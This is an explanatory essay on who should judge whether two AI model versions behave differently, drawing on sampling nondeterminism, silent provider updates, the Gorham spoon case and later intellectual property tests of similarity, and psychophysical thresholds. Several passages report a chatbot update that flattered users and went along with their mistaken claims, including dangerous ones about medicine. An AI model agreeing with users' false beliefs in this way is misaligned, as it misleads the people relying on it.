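# Whose Perception Should Decide Whether Two AI Model Behaviors Meaningfully Differ

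## What it means for two AI behaviors to differ

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run these models on their own servers, and people use them through a chat product or through an API, which lets other software send requests. The companies keep changing the models, and each time somebody has to judge whether the behavior has changed and whether the change is large or harmful enough to act on, for instance by withdrawing the new version. The verdict of "same" or "different" can come from ordinary users, specialists, other language models or statistical tests, and its source is called the *observer*. Observers often disagree, and it can be hard to tell what they disagree about, because even an unchanged model will answer the same question in different ways.

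### One model, many answers

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks unlikely tokens; at temperature zero it always picks the most probable one. Each token affects the probabilities for the next, so two replies that first differ by a single word can end up very different.

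An unchanged model can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature zero, a setting that should make them identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes running the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different replies. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The replies varied because a server handles many people's requests in one batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on traffic, changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order gives a very slightly different sum, which occasionally changes which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. When the company's engineers switched to routines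 that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

Comparing the behavior of two models requires comparing their probability distributions over possible replies to each prompt, not single replies. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts two APIs as equivalent only if these distributions match for all prompts. Let P(y | x) be the probability that one model answers prompt x with text y, and Q(y | x) the same probability for the other model. The two behave identically when P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every x and every y.

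Nobody can check that directly. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^250 possible 50-token replies, which is why *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) treats listing them all as infeasible. Every comparison therefore relies on samples of prompts and replies. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, compares 32 models by their responses to the same 10,000 prompts. But even a large sample can miss a difference if it leaves out the prompts that would reveal it. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) points out that the effects of a change can be subtle and can depend on context. If a change affected only a model's answers about medicines, testing the model on arithmetic would not detect it.

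Most people see only one of the many outputs a model could give to a prompt. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models, and one of them called it "a huge problem" that a single output from model A could just as well have come from model B. Another had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times to see the rare replies. The interviews also showed that text has no agreed unit of variation, a problem that more samples will not solve. One participant asked a model for stories about a boy and his pet and got many different plots, all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. Whether those stories count as similar depends on what the reader wants from them.

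### How behavior changes

The most familiar cause is new training, which changes the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Each involved further training on examples of ideal answers and then on reward signals that favor some replies over others. More training can make a model worse in some respects. In *The Moving Target* (2026), scores on trustworthiness benchmarks changed by 8 points on average between neighboring generations of open chat models, and 47.5% of the changes were declines.

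A model's behavior can also change while its weights stay the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to Claude Code, a programming assistant, in spring 2026. In March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning before each answer from high to medium. Later that month it shipped a bug that made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. Software meant to clear old reasoning once, after a session had sat idle for over an hour, kept clearing it at every turn. In April the company added a line to the system prompt, the provider's standing instructions to the model, asking for final replies of 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop from that line. Bugs can also occur deeper in the infrastructure that runs the model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance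 Issues* (2025) reports that three separate faults had earlier degraded Claude's output on and off for several weeks.

Providers also compress weights to save money and time, storing each number in fewer bits. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, tested a small Llama model on 25,282 questions before and after compression. Going from 16 bits to 4 lowered its accuracy from 42.4% to 40.7%, and 12.6% of the questions flipped between right and wrong. One 8-bit version flipped 8.7% of the questions but lost no measurable accuracy, because the gains and losses cancelled out. Running the uncompressed model a second time flipped only 1.3%. An observer would have had to compare individual answers, not just total scores, to notice that the 8-bit version differed from the original.

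Finally, a provider can put a different model behind the same name. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered undated names that they later switched to newer models, alongside dated names for fixed versions, as Chen, Zheng and Zhu note in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). Outsiders seldom learn which kind of change occurred. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 API endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Two of the four providers they describe contacting never replied, and the other two said they could not share details.

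### The usual ways of comparing

Most comparisons use one of five methods. A *benchmark* gives both versions the same fixed set of questions and compares their scores. An *A/B test* gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their ratings and habits with those of users who still have the old version. In a *side-by-side vote*, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. On Chatbot Arena, the public website that Chen and colleagues studied, voters learn the models' names only after voting and may also declare a tie or call both answers bad. An *expert spot check* is less structured. At OpenAI, experienced staff talk with a new model before launch to get a feel for it, and call this a "vibe check". A *model judge* is a language model that compares or grades the outputs of other models. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects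 on LLM Performance* (2026), for example, uses GPT-4o to judge pairs of responses and measures how often one model loses to the other.

Each method samples different prompts and records different features of the replies. A benchmark that scores only correctness won't detect even a large change in tone, while a user in an A/B test may respond to the tone and not notice a wrong answer.

### Three questions in one

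"Has the model changed?" can mean three things: whether the two output distributions differ at all, whether a given observer can tell them apart, and whether the difference matters. People switch between these questions without noticing, even though the answers can be very different.

Suppose the old version of a chatbot goes along with a user's mistaken claim 20% of the time and the new version does so 23% of the time, with everything else unchanged. Their response distributions therefore differ.

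Suppose a lay user, someone with no special training in judging models, makes ten mistaken claims to each version and counts how often each one agrees. By binomial arithmetic, 46% of such users will see more agreement from the new version, 33% will see more from the old one, and 21% will see no difference, which is barely better than guessing. A benchmark with 10,000 mistaken claims per version would typically show a rise about five times its standard error, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The same difference is therefore detectable to one observer and practically undetectable to another, so it makes no sense to call a difference "detectable" without saying by whom.

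Whether the three points matter also depends on what the users are mostly wrong about. Mistakes about the release dates of films do little harm, but mistakes about whether it is safe to stop taking a medicine can be dangerous. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, written when the company withdrew an overly flattering update in April 2025, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If one in a hundred of them brought one such dangerous belief to the chatbot each week, a three-point rise would mean 150,000 extra endorsements a week, and hardly any of those users could tell that the model had changed.

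Conversely, everyone would notice if a version opened every reply with a new greeting, but that change might not justify any decision. Replies can also differ only in wording. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* observes that two replies can have different probabilities and still give a patient the same treatment recommendation. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that engineers looking into complaints about Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, found two extra newline characters in the text reaching the model. After further analysis, they concluded that these did not affect its performance.

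### Two errors and who pays for them

An observer can err by saying "same" when the behavior has changed (a *missed change*) or "different" when it hasn't (a *false alarm*). Statisticians call these type II and type I errors, respectively.

Undetected changes mainly harm the people who depend on the model, often without their knowing it. Chauvin and colleagues name developers, whose applications may stop working properly; researchers, who need to be able to repeat their experiments; and regulators, who assess a model once and assume that the provider keeps serving it. The list should also include users who act on worse advice.

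A false alarm usually harms the provider first. The Codex investigation gives an idea of how much work one can create, though it was not a pure false alarm, since the engineers found several small faults and no single large one. According to Tibo, a dedicated squad worked on nothing else from Monday to Friday, and the team began triaging more than 100 issues a day. Users are also harmed if an alarm leads a provider to withdraw a version that was an improvement.

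Even careful observers can raise false alarms, because their own standards may have changed. Chen and colleagues examined 1.26 million blind votes from Chatbot Arena, cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of fixed model versions. For the same pair, the share of votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. During 2024, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes did not change. They attribute the rise to better models raising people's standards. The data contain no prompt texts, so harder questions could account for some of the rise, but it persisted on easy prompts and when the same voter judged the same pair again. A provider that tracked only the "both are bad" votes would have seen an apparent steady decline in a model that had not changed.

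The same observer can often miss real differences and often report ones that aren't there. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) compared two versions of a Llama model on about 2,000 questions, asking each question ten times to separate lasting change from chance. He then checked the common practice of asking once against these results. The single pass missed 42% of the questions on which performance had reliably changed, and 25% of the questions it flagged as changed had not reliably changed. Only the single pass ran at temperature zero, so some of the disagreement may come from the temperature setting rather than the small sample.

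The table below uses the invented chatbot to show the trade-off between false alarms and missed differences. Each observer says "different" when the new version's rate of agreement exceeds the old one's by a set amount. The false-alarm column shows how often that happens if both versions have a true agreement rate of 20%, and the last column shows how often the observer misses the true rise from 20% to 23%. All figures are approximate.

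| Mistaken claims put to each version | Rise that counts as "different" | False alarms | Missed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | any rise | 39% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 1 point | 29% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 5% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1.5 points | 0.4% | 0.5% |

With 1,000 claims, making the rule stricter always reduces false alarms but increases missed changes. Psychologists call the strictness of the rule the criterion and measure it separately from sensitivity, or d', which improves in the last row. More evidence reduces both errors, but it also makes smaller differences detectable. With a million claims per version, an observer could reliably detect a rise of a quarter of a point. This would not be a false alarm, since the change is real, but the provider would face much the same investigation as it would after one.

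Real observers differ in how many replies they can examine and how consistently they can judge them. A lay user sees a handful of replies and applies a standard that may drift. An expert has more practice but can still read only a limited number, while a statistical test can process thousands and consistently applies whatever threshold someone set. Choosing an observer therefore roughly determines how many real changes will be missed and how many false alarms will be raised. Since users bear most of the harm from missed changes and providers most of the harm from false alarms, the choice also determines whose losses count for more. Intellectual property law makes this choice when it leaves the verdict to an "ordinary observer", a typical buyer or member of the audience.

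## How intellectual property law chooses its observer

Intellectual property law lets people stop others from copying their inventions, designs, creative works and brands. Most disputes are about whether two things are too similar, and judges must first decide whose perception counts, as they did in the leading case, which was about spoons. Unlike with a model update, a verdict of "same" is what triggers action, because it makes the defendant liable.

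### The cottage pattern

In July 1861 the silversmiths Gorham & Co. obtained a design patent, which protects how an article looks, not how it works, on a handle for tablespoons and forks. Their "cottage" pattern became the most successful plain pattern in many years. People in the trade estimated that only one in ten to one in fifty new patterns succeeded, and the dies for each new pattern cost $3,000 to $4,000. In 1867 and 1868 Le Roy White patented two handles that looked much like Gorham's. Gorham's company sued George White, who sold large quantities of spoons and forks in those patterns.

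All three handles had raised threads along the edges and small scrolls at the shoulders and near the tip. On Gorham's handle, the scrolls interrupted the outer thread, and those at the tip turned outward. On White's, the outer thread ran unbroken around the handle, and the scrolls turned inward. Gorham's stem had two thin threads on each side, while White's had a single wider one.

Both sides in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Gorham Company v. White* (1871) called many witnesses, and the case report preserves much of the testimony from Gorham's. E. W. Sperry, a manufacturer for 37 years, thought that "not one man in fifty" could tell the spoons apart from opposite ends of a table. Martin Smith, a Detroit jeweler, guessed that seven out of ten customers would mistake White's for the cottage pattern if they saw it in a different store. Charles Tiffany, a spoon dealer for more than 25 years, admitted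 that he might be misled himself if nobody had told him of the difference beforehand. But John Gleave, a die-sinker, thought buyers would notice on a second comparison. Edward Moore, a designer at Tiffany's, called the patterns substantially different but still expected ordinary purchasers to confuse them.

An equal number of witnesses for White swore that the designs were substantially different. One of them, Edward Renwick, listed fifteen differences between Gorham's handle and White's first design, and sixteen between Gorham's handle and White's second. The two sides disagreed mainly about how closely a person ought to look and how much a turned scroll should count, and hardly at all about what a person could see on the handles.

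In *Gorham Manuf'g Co. v. White* (1870), Judge Samuel Blatchford of the Circuit Court, S.D. New York, ruled for White and refused to use the ordinary observer as the test. He thought the idea hopelessly vague, since Gorham's own witnesses said the same buyer could be fooled at a glance but not on a second look. He also wanted one rule for all patents, and since two equally useful machines can be different inventions, he saw no reason to treat two designs as one because they please the eye equally. In his view, a design patent covered the means of producing an appearance, not the appearance itself. He called the casual shopper's observation "worthless, because it is casual, heedless and unintelligent". He preferred an observer in the trade who was used to comparing designs and had both articles side by side. He then compared the handles thread by thread and found that they differed.

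The U.S. Supreme Court reversed him, with three justices dissenting. Justice William Strong reasoned from the statute's purpose, which was to encourage the decorative arts. A new design earns its maker money because its appearance attracts buyers, so Strong concluded that two designs are the same if they look the same, even if their lines differ.

He had two reasons for rejecting an expert test. The first was that it "would destroy all the protection" that Congress had intended. Nobody had ever copied a design so closely that an expert could not tell the copy from the original. An experienced artist can tell a counterfeit banknote from a real one, and an engraver can reportedly tell apart two prints from the same plate. If two designs count as the same only when an expert cannot tell them apart, no two designs will ever count as the same, and an imitator can escape liability with a change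 as small as reversing a decorative scroll.

The second concerned the people who buy spoons. Most are ordinary people giving ordinary attention, and if they buy White's spoon thinking it is Gorham's, Gorham loses a sale that the patent was meant to secure. The Court therefore held that a design infringes if an ordinary observer, "giving such attention as a purchaser usually gives", would mistake it for the patented one and buy it.

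The first reason is weaker than it looks. Blatchford had asked whether an expert would call the handles *substantially* the same, not whether an expert could tell them apart, and several of Gorham's experts did call them substantially the same while seeing every difference. Strong showed that the test cannot be whether an expert can detect a difference, but he left open whether it could be how important an expert judges the difference to be. Still, Blatchford's opinion suggests why Strong was worried, because its side-by-side comparison turned into a list of threads.

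Only the second reason singles out the buyer. The patent owner is the one who sues, but the owner's loss happens only when a buyer is deceived. A silversmith's ability to tell the two patterns apart does nothing to prevent that loss, because he is not the one buying forks. Judges reason the same way in other parts of intellectual property law, looking for the person whose perception leads to the owner's harm.

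The Court still relied on experts to learn what an ordinary buyer would perceive, and the report lists no such buyer among the witnesses. "Seven out of ten" and "not one man in fifty" were guesses by people who sold silverware, and nobody had tested them by showing the spoons to customers.

### An observer who knows earlier designs

Strong's buyer may be unfamiliar with the product. Someone who has never seen a nail buffer may think that any two look alike, and would then credit one designer with features that the whole trade has used for years. For a long time, courts dealt with this problem by adding the "point of novelty" test, which required that the defendant had also copied whatever was new in the patented design.

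In *Egyptian Goddess v. Swisa* (2008), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears American patent cases, abolished the separate requirement and instead asked whether an ordinary observer "familiar with the prior art", meaning earlier designs, would be deceived into thinking the two designs were the same. The case concerned two hollow, square nail buffers, one with pads on three sides and the other with pads on all four. The judges reasoned that an observer who knows earlier buffers will pay more attention to the features that differ from them, and they found no infringement.

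The law professors Fromer and Lemley (2014), in *The Audience in Intellectual Property Infringement*, think the change was a mistake. They quote Lemley's earlier comparison with a patent on a car whose only new feature is an intermittent windshield wiper. He argued that under the new rule, the patent's owner could sue the maker of a similar car without the wiper. The comparison seems too harsh if judges take the observer's knowledge seriously, because a person who knew earlier cars would look for the wiper first. It is fairer as a warning about juries, who have to imagine a buyer with knowledge of design history that few buyers have.

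European Union law goes a little further in the same direction. A design infringes if it does not produce a different overall impression on an "informed user". In *PepsiCo v. Grupo Promer* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice placed this user between the average consumer, who needs no special knowledge and usually makes no direct comparison, and the expert with detailed technical knowledge. The informed user knows the existing designs, is fairly attentive and compares the two products directly where possible. This restores the side-by-side comparison Blatchford wanted without requiring the observer to be a member of the trade.

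### Copyright's two steps

When American courts compare two songs, films, programs or other works in a copyright case, they allow expert testimony on one question but not on another. This division goes back to *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), in which the songwriter Ira Arnstein accused Cole Porter of stealing his tunes. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, separated the two questions.

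The first question was whether Porter had copied Arnstein's songs. Evidence could include his access to the songs and similarities too close to be chance or convention. Experts could testify here and analyze the music, since it takes training to know which chord progressions are common. The second question was whether Porter had taken enough to make the copying unlawful. The judges wrote that the test for this was "the response of the ordinary lay hearer", and that expert dissection was irrelevant. Experts could testify on this question only to help the jury judge how lay listeners would react.

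The judges' explanation closely resembles Strong's. They reasoned that the law protects a composer's income from the public's enjoyment of the songs, not the composer's reputation among musicians. The jury should therefore ask whether Porter took "so much of what is pleasing to the ears of lay listeners" that he wronged Arnstein. The judges also thought it proper to keep tone-deaf people off the jury. Judge Charles Clark dissented, arguing that music appeals to the intellect as well as the emotions. He feared that clever plaintiffs would use slight resemblances to win money from juries.

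The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, set out a different two-step test in *Sid & Marty Krofft v. McDonald's* (1977). The makers of the children's show *H.R. Pufnstuf* had accused McDonald's of copying the show's fantasy world in advertisements. Under what judges now call the *extrinsic test*, the two sides compare specific elements such as plot, dialogue, mood, pace and characters, often with expert help. Under the *intrinsic test*, jurors decide whether an ordinary, reasonable audience would find the works alike in "total concept and feel", and no expert may testify. The plaintiff has to pass both tests. McDonald's pointed to costume details, much as Renwick had pointed to threads. The judges doubted that an ordinary person, "let alone a child", would even notice that one character wore a cummerbund and the other a diplomat's sash.

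The remark about children raises the question of who counts as an ordinary observer. In *Dawson v. Hinshaw Music* (1990), a dispute over a spiritual, the Fourth Circuit answered that it is a member of the work's intended audience. That audience is usually the general public. But if the buyers have special expertise that affects what they buy, as choir directors choosing sheet music may, the court should judge similarity as they would. The Fourth Circuit thought *Arnstein* had meant this, and that other courts had misread it by always using a generic layperson.

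Fromer and Lemley describe several further variants, and the table sets them beside the main rules.

| Court and kind of case | Whose view decides whether the copying was wrongful | Expert testimony on that question |
|---|---|---|
| Second Circuit, most works | Ordinary lay observer | Only about how lay people react |
| Second Circuit, works that include public-domain material | "More discerning" ordinary observer, who compares only the protected elements | The observer is still a layperson |
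| Second Circuit, software | Software expert | Yes |
| Ninth Circuit, extrinsic test | Expert, comparing listed elements | Yes |
| Ninth Circuit, intrinsic test | Ordinary reasonable audience | No |
| Ninth Circuit, a video game case | A "discerning 17.5 year-old boy" | No |
| Fourth Circuit | Intended audience | Where needed to show how a specialist audience would judge |

The software row is an exception to the pattern. The Second Circuit let an expert decide because it thought lay people could not understand the programs well enough to compare them, whoever the customers were. It chose the observer for competence, whereas the court in *Arnstein* had chosen the listeners whose enjoyment earned the composer money.

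### Skilled people and shoppers

Patent law for inventions, as opposed to designs, uses an expert's perspective. Judges interpret a patent's claims, the sentences that define the invention, as a "person having ordinary skill in the art" would have read them. This imaginary person knows all the relevant earlier work and has ordinary creativity. Judges set the level of skill from factors such as workers' education and the speed of innovation in the field. Courts use the same perspective to decide whether a product that falls just outside the claims' wording is equivalent to the invention, for instance by asking whether a skilled worker would have known that one part could replace another.

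An expert suits this task because the owner's contribution is a way of doing something. In Fromer and Lemley's example, a shopper may see Velcro and zippers as just two ways to close a jacket, but an engineer sees two different mechanisms, so the inventor of one should not be able to forbid the other. The engineer would also recognize Velcro on a shoe and Velcro in heart surgery as the same invention.

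Trademark law goes to the other extreme. A trademark is a name, logo or other sign that identifies who made a product, and infringement depends on whether real consumers are likely to be confused about who made it. Judges weigh several factors, including the similarity of the marks, evidence of actual confusion and the care buyers usually take. They have found infringement where as few as 10% of consumers were likely to be confused. In such a case, the decisive observers are the most easily confused tenth of the market, and jurors have to imagine how those consumers would see the marks, even if they would never make the mistake themselves.

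Another problem is that a juror may spend days looking at two labels as lawyers discuss them, while a shopper only glances at a crowded shelf. Surveys of real buyers could help, but in one sample that Fromer and Lemley cite, parties presented survey evidence in only 20% of decided trademark cases.

A court that chooses "an ordinary observer" must also decide what that person already knows, whether the two things are side by side, whether anyone has warned of a difference, and what share of such people must be fooled. The Court did not specify a share in *Gorham*. Fromer and Lemley suggest a majority as the natural share, because a civil plaintiff has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. They accept that a lower share may make sense where a little confusion already does substantial harm.

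### Does the choice of audience decide the case?

Fromer and Lemley argue that the choice of audience explains much of why these branches of law define infringement so differently. This choice can also decide individual disputes. For example, a patient who gets the same relief from two painkillers may consider them the same, even though a chemist may consider them different because of their structures.

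Their examples show that experts are not always stricter than consumers, although the spoons suggest they are. Two word processors may look quite different to users while running on nearly identical source code. Two songs in different genres may share a distinctive musical progression that only a musician hears. In both cases, the expert would call the pair the same and the consumer would call them different. Experts consider how a thing works or was made, while consumers consider whether one product will do in place of the other, so taking more care would not turn one kind of judgment into the other.

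Fromer and Lemley propose that to prove infringement, a plaintiff should have to show both *technical similarity*, as experts judge it, and *market substitution*, as consumers judge it. They argue that a defendant whose product is not technically similar has made something new, and that competition from a new product is not a wrong even if it takes customers. If consumers would not substitute the defendant's product for the owner's, they say, the copying does the owner little harm and does not weaken the incentive to create. They think copyright, which mixes expert and lay judgments, comes closest to the right approach.

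A rule that requires two audiences to reach a verdict of "same" can never find more infringement than either audience would alone. It protects defendants from the peculiarities of one audience, but it also clears some whom a single audience would have found liable. Under such a rule, *Gorham* might have come out differently. White's spoons plainly competed with Gorham's, but a judge who asked experts about the novel details of the ornament could well have reached Blatchford's result.

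Another reason not to rely on consumers alone is that their perceptions partly depend on what the law has allowed. Fromer and Lemley borrow an example from Lemley and Stacey Dogan. Shoppers who see a store's own cola next to Coca-Cola don't assume that the two companies have a deal, because stores have always been free to arrange shelves that way. If judges had forbidden this from the start, it would be unusual, more shoppers would suspect a connection, and the ban would seem justified. In a case about a parody advertisement, only 6% of those surveyed were confused, but nearly half thought the parodist should have needed permission. A consumer test can also hurt consumers, because they have fewer products to choose from if everything they see as a substitute infringes.

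The proposal has problems, several of which Fromer and Lemley raise themselves. The consumer half requires defining the owner's market, and an owner who can demand a license fee for any use can claim the whole world as a market. Jurors would also have to imagine two kinds of people, but psychological studies suggest that people model others by starting from themselves and adjusting. Fromer and Lemley also mention a less drastic arrangement in which experts alone decide infringement and market harm determines the damages. This would let one observer decide whether the works are too similar and another decide how much that matters.

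### Experiments on lay judgment

All of this assumes that jurors can compare two works as an ordinary member of the audience would. But before jurors in a copyright case make that comparison, they have usually heard who made the original, how hard it was to make and how the defendant copied it. They are supposed to put this aside and look only at the works.

In *Judging Similarity*, Balganesh, Manta and Wilkinson-Ryan (2014) tested whether people can judge how similar two works are without being influenced by whether one was copied. They asked 152 people, recruited online, to rate the similarity of eight pairs of images from 1 to 7. Two groups saw the same images, but one read that the second artist in each pair had not known of the first work, and the other read that the second artist had copied it. The researchers told everyone to judge only the works themselves. The average rating was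 4.28 in the first group and 4.61 in the second. If the information made no difference, a gap that large would arise less than one time in a hundred.

The effect was uneven. The rating for one pair of rugs rose from 3.51 to 4.20, while the ratings for the pair based on *American Gothic* were nearly identical, at 4.84 and 4.83. Only two of the eight pairs, both of them rugs, showed a statistically significant difference on their own. Without those two, the overall result fell just short of the usual threshold (p = 0.068). So knowledge of copying probably raises ratings, but only modestly and perhaps mainly for certain kinds of image.

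In their second study, Balganesh and colleagues told 493 people that a finding of substantial similarity could make the copier liable, and asked them to rate the similarity of a single pair of images from 1 to 10. Everyone knew that the second image was a copy. Some people read that the photographer had spent two months preparing the original, others that it had taken ten minutes. The two-month group gave an average rating of 7.2, and the ten-minute group gave 6.7. In the two-month group, 28.7% rated the images nearly identical (9 or 10), compared with 20.1% in the ten-minute group. American copyright law gives no credit for hard work as such, so jurors are not supposed to consider how long the original took to prepare.

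Other participants read either that the copy had cut sales of the original by more than 60% or that sales had not changed. The two groups' ratings did not differ, but this null result deserves less weight than the other findings because only 141 people took part in the comparison. The researchers dropped it after seeing the first results and assigned the remaining participants to the comparison of effort. That also somewhat weakens the finding on effort (p = 0.03), because adding participants after looking at the data makes a chance difference more likely to appear significant.

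If the null result holds up, it weakens the case that a lay verdict of "similar" tracks market harm. The participants responded to the photographer's labor but not to lost sales. However, they were not shopping, and Fromer and Lemley would want to ask them instead whether they would buy one image in place of the other.

Balganesh and colleagues offer two explanations. People who know something is a copy may search harder for resemblances, or they may want to punish the copier and so give higher similarity ratings. Ratings alone cannot show whether participants saw more similarity or needed less of it to give a high score.

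The researchers acknowledge that their participants only rated similarity and didn't have to decide whether it was "substantial". They also note that real jurors take more time and hear far more evidence, which could reduce the influence of any single fact. But a real trial also features a sympathetic creator and a lawyer determined to make the copier look bad, so the researchers suspect that their neutral sentences understate the problem.

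A song can have one copyright in the composition and another in the recording, and a jury may have to compare only the compositions. In an earlier experiment that Balganesh and colleagues summarize, Jamie Lund found that lay listeners could not separate the two, and compared the performances when they heard recordings. Performance style can then make similar tunes sound different or different tunes sound alike. This is a more serious objection to relying on lay listeners than the effect of background stories, because withholding the stories would not fix it.

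In almost every copyright trial, the plaintiff's side points out the alleged similarities. Lee and Moshirnia's *Is the Lay Audience Real or Fake?*, a project announced in 2025, tests whether lay people find two works substantially similar more often after being told what to look for. Lee and Moshirnia predict that they do, which would mean the verdict comes from a "litigation audience" rather than a lay one. Their abstract gives no results, and none seem to have appeared since.

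The same problem arose in *Gorham*. Strong thought the differences between the handles would escape notice "unless observation is stimulated by a suspicion", and Tiffany said he could be fooled if nobody warned him. The Second Circuit likewise describes an observer who would overlook the differences "unless he set out to detect the disparities". No juror is in that position, because jurors know from the first day that similarity is in dispute, and each side tells them what to notice.

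### What defenders of the lay test can say

The experiments show that information that should be irrelevant changes lay people's ratings, but not that experts would be unaffected. Balganesh and colleagues tested no experts, who may also look harder for resemblances once they know that someone copied. The results also don't bear on the reason for choosing the lay audience, which is that the owner stands to lose its purchases and enjoyment. Two proposed remedies would keep the lay observer but change the conditions of viewing. If their prediction holds, Lee and Moshirnia would consider overruling *Arnstein* in favor of a test of what ordinary audiences actually perceive. Irina Manta, who co-wrote *Judging Similarity*, has proposed surveying the intended audience instead of relying on a jury's guess.

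Shyamkrishna Balganesh has defended the lay judgment on different grounds. In earlier work, which Balganesh and colleagues describe, he argued that a finding of similarity stands in for a moral judgment about whether the defendant wronged the creator, and that courts should openly accept this. On that view, a jury that considers the creator's effort is doing part of its job. This defense requires giving up the claim that jurors are reporting what they perceive, because if "similar" partly means "wrongfully taken", the verdict is not good evidence of how alike the two works look.

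Ninth Circuit judges are now reconsidering the lay test in a case about a tattoo. Kat Von D (surname Von Drachenberg) traced Jeffrey Sedlik's photographic portrait of Miles Davis and inked it on a client's arm. A jury found that the works were not substantially similar. If knowing that a work was copied reliably made people more likely to judge it similar, Sedlik should have won easily, since the image was traced, though one verdict is weak evidence either way.

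In January 2026 a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel upheld the verdict in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg*, a case about a tattoo. IP Update's *Top Gun and all that jazz* (2026) notes that a second decision, in a case against Paramount Pictures, restated the same two-part test, so a plaintiff still had to pass both the objective comparison and the jury's holistic one. But two of the *Sedlik* judges called for an end to the holistic comparison, known as the intrinsic test, describing it as "flawed" and "standardless", according to Bloomberg Government's *Tattoo Copyright Case Sparks Calls to Replace 'Similarity' Test*.

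Morgan Lewis' *Judges Criticize Ninth Circuit's Copyright Infringement Test in Concurring Opinions* (2026) explains one of their complaints, which concerned appeals. A defendant who loses can often ask a higher court to review the extrinsic comparison, because it rests on stated elements that the court can check. But a plaintiff who loses on the intrinsic test has almost nothing to appeal, since the jury gives no reasons for its impression. The same objection would apply to any observer who answers only "same" or "different", however well that observer represents the audience.

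In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and vacated the January ruling, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Grants Rare Rehearing In Kat Von D Tattoo Fight*. Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case* reports that at the new hearing that autumn, Sedlik's lawyer urged the judges to abolish the intrinsic test. If they do so without replacing it, only the comparison that allows expert testimony will remain. They do not appear to have ruled by early December.

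## How detection thresholds are measured

The silver dealers in *Gorham* guessed how many customers would mistake one spoon for another. Psychologists measure such mistakes with methods from psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive. Balganesh and colleagues could not tell whether people who gave a copy a higher similarity rating saw more similarity or needed less of it to give that rating. Psychophysical methods also address that question.

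### The just noticeable difference

Suppose a researcher shows an observer two chatbot replies and asks which is longer. One reply always has 200 words, and the researcher varies how many extra words the other has. With one extra word, the observer can only guess, so she is right about half the time. With 100 extra words, she is almost always right. In between, her accuracy rises gradually, because the same difference looks larger on some trials than on others. The curve relating her accuracy to the size of the difference is her *psychometric function*. Its horizontal axis usually shows a physical property of the stimulus (Wichmann and Hill, 2001, *The psychometric function*).

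The usual formula, which appears in *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures*, is

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x)

Here x is the size of the difference, ψ(x) is the proportion of correct answers, and F(x) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The guess rate γ is the accuracy of someone who can't perceive the difference, which is 0.5 in a two-way choice. The lapse rate λ covers mistakes unrelated to the size of the difference, such as pressing the wrong key.

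If the observer never lapses and F is a cumulative normal curve with a midpoint of 20 words and a standard deviation of 10, she will be right 58% of the time with 10 extra words, 75% with 20 and 92% with 30. To set a threshold, the researcher picks a level of accuracy and finds the difference in length that produces it. Her threshold is 20 words at 75% accuracy, which is halfway between guessing and perfect accuracy, and about 28 words at 90%. Both thresholds are correct because the curve rises gradually, with no point at which she suddenly starts to notice the difference.

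Psychologists call such a threshold the *just noticeable difference*. Lasky (2025) defines it as the smallest difference that people detect at least half of the time. This definition makes sense when people are asked whether they notice a difference, but in a two-way choice, they can be right half of the time by guessing.

The nineteenth-century anatomist Ernst Weber found that the just noticeable difference grows in proportion to the original stimulus. In symbols, ΔI / I = k, where I is the original intensity, ΔI is the just noticeable difference and k is a constant. If this rule holds for reply length, an observer who needs 20 extra words to notice that a reply is longer than a 200-word one would need 100 extra words when the original is 1,000 words.

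Weber's law is only an approximation, even for simple shapes. In *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) showed 150 people pairs of marks that differed by up to 10% in one feature, and asked whether they were the same or different. The threshold for color saturation rose steadily with saturation, as the law predicts. The threshold for lightness barely changed over most of the range and then fell steeply near white. The researchers also ranked six features by the size of the difference at which 75% of answers were "different", smallest first. Lightness ranked near the bottom for dark marks and first for the lightest.

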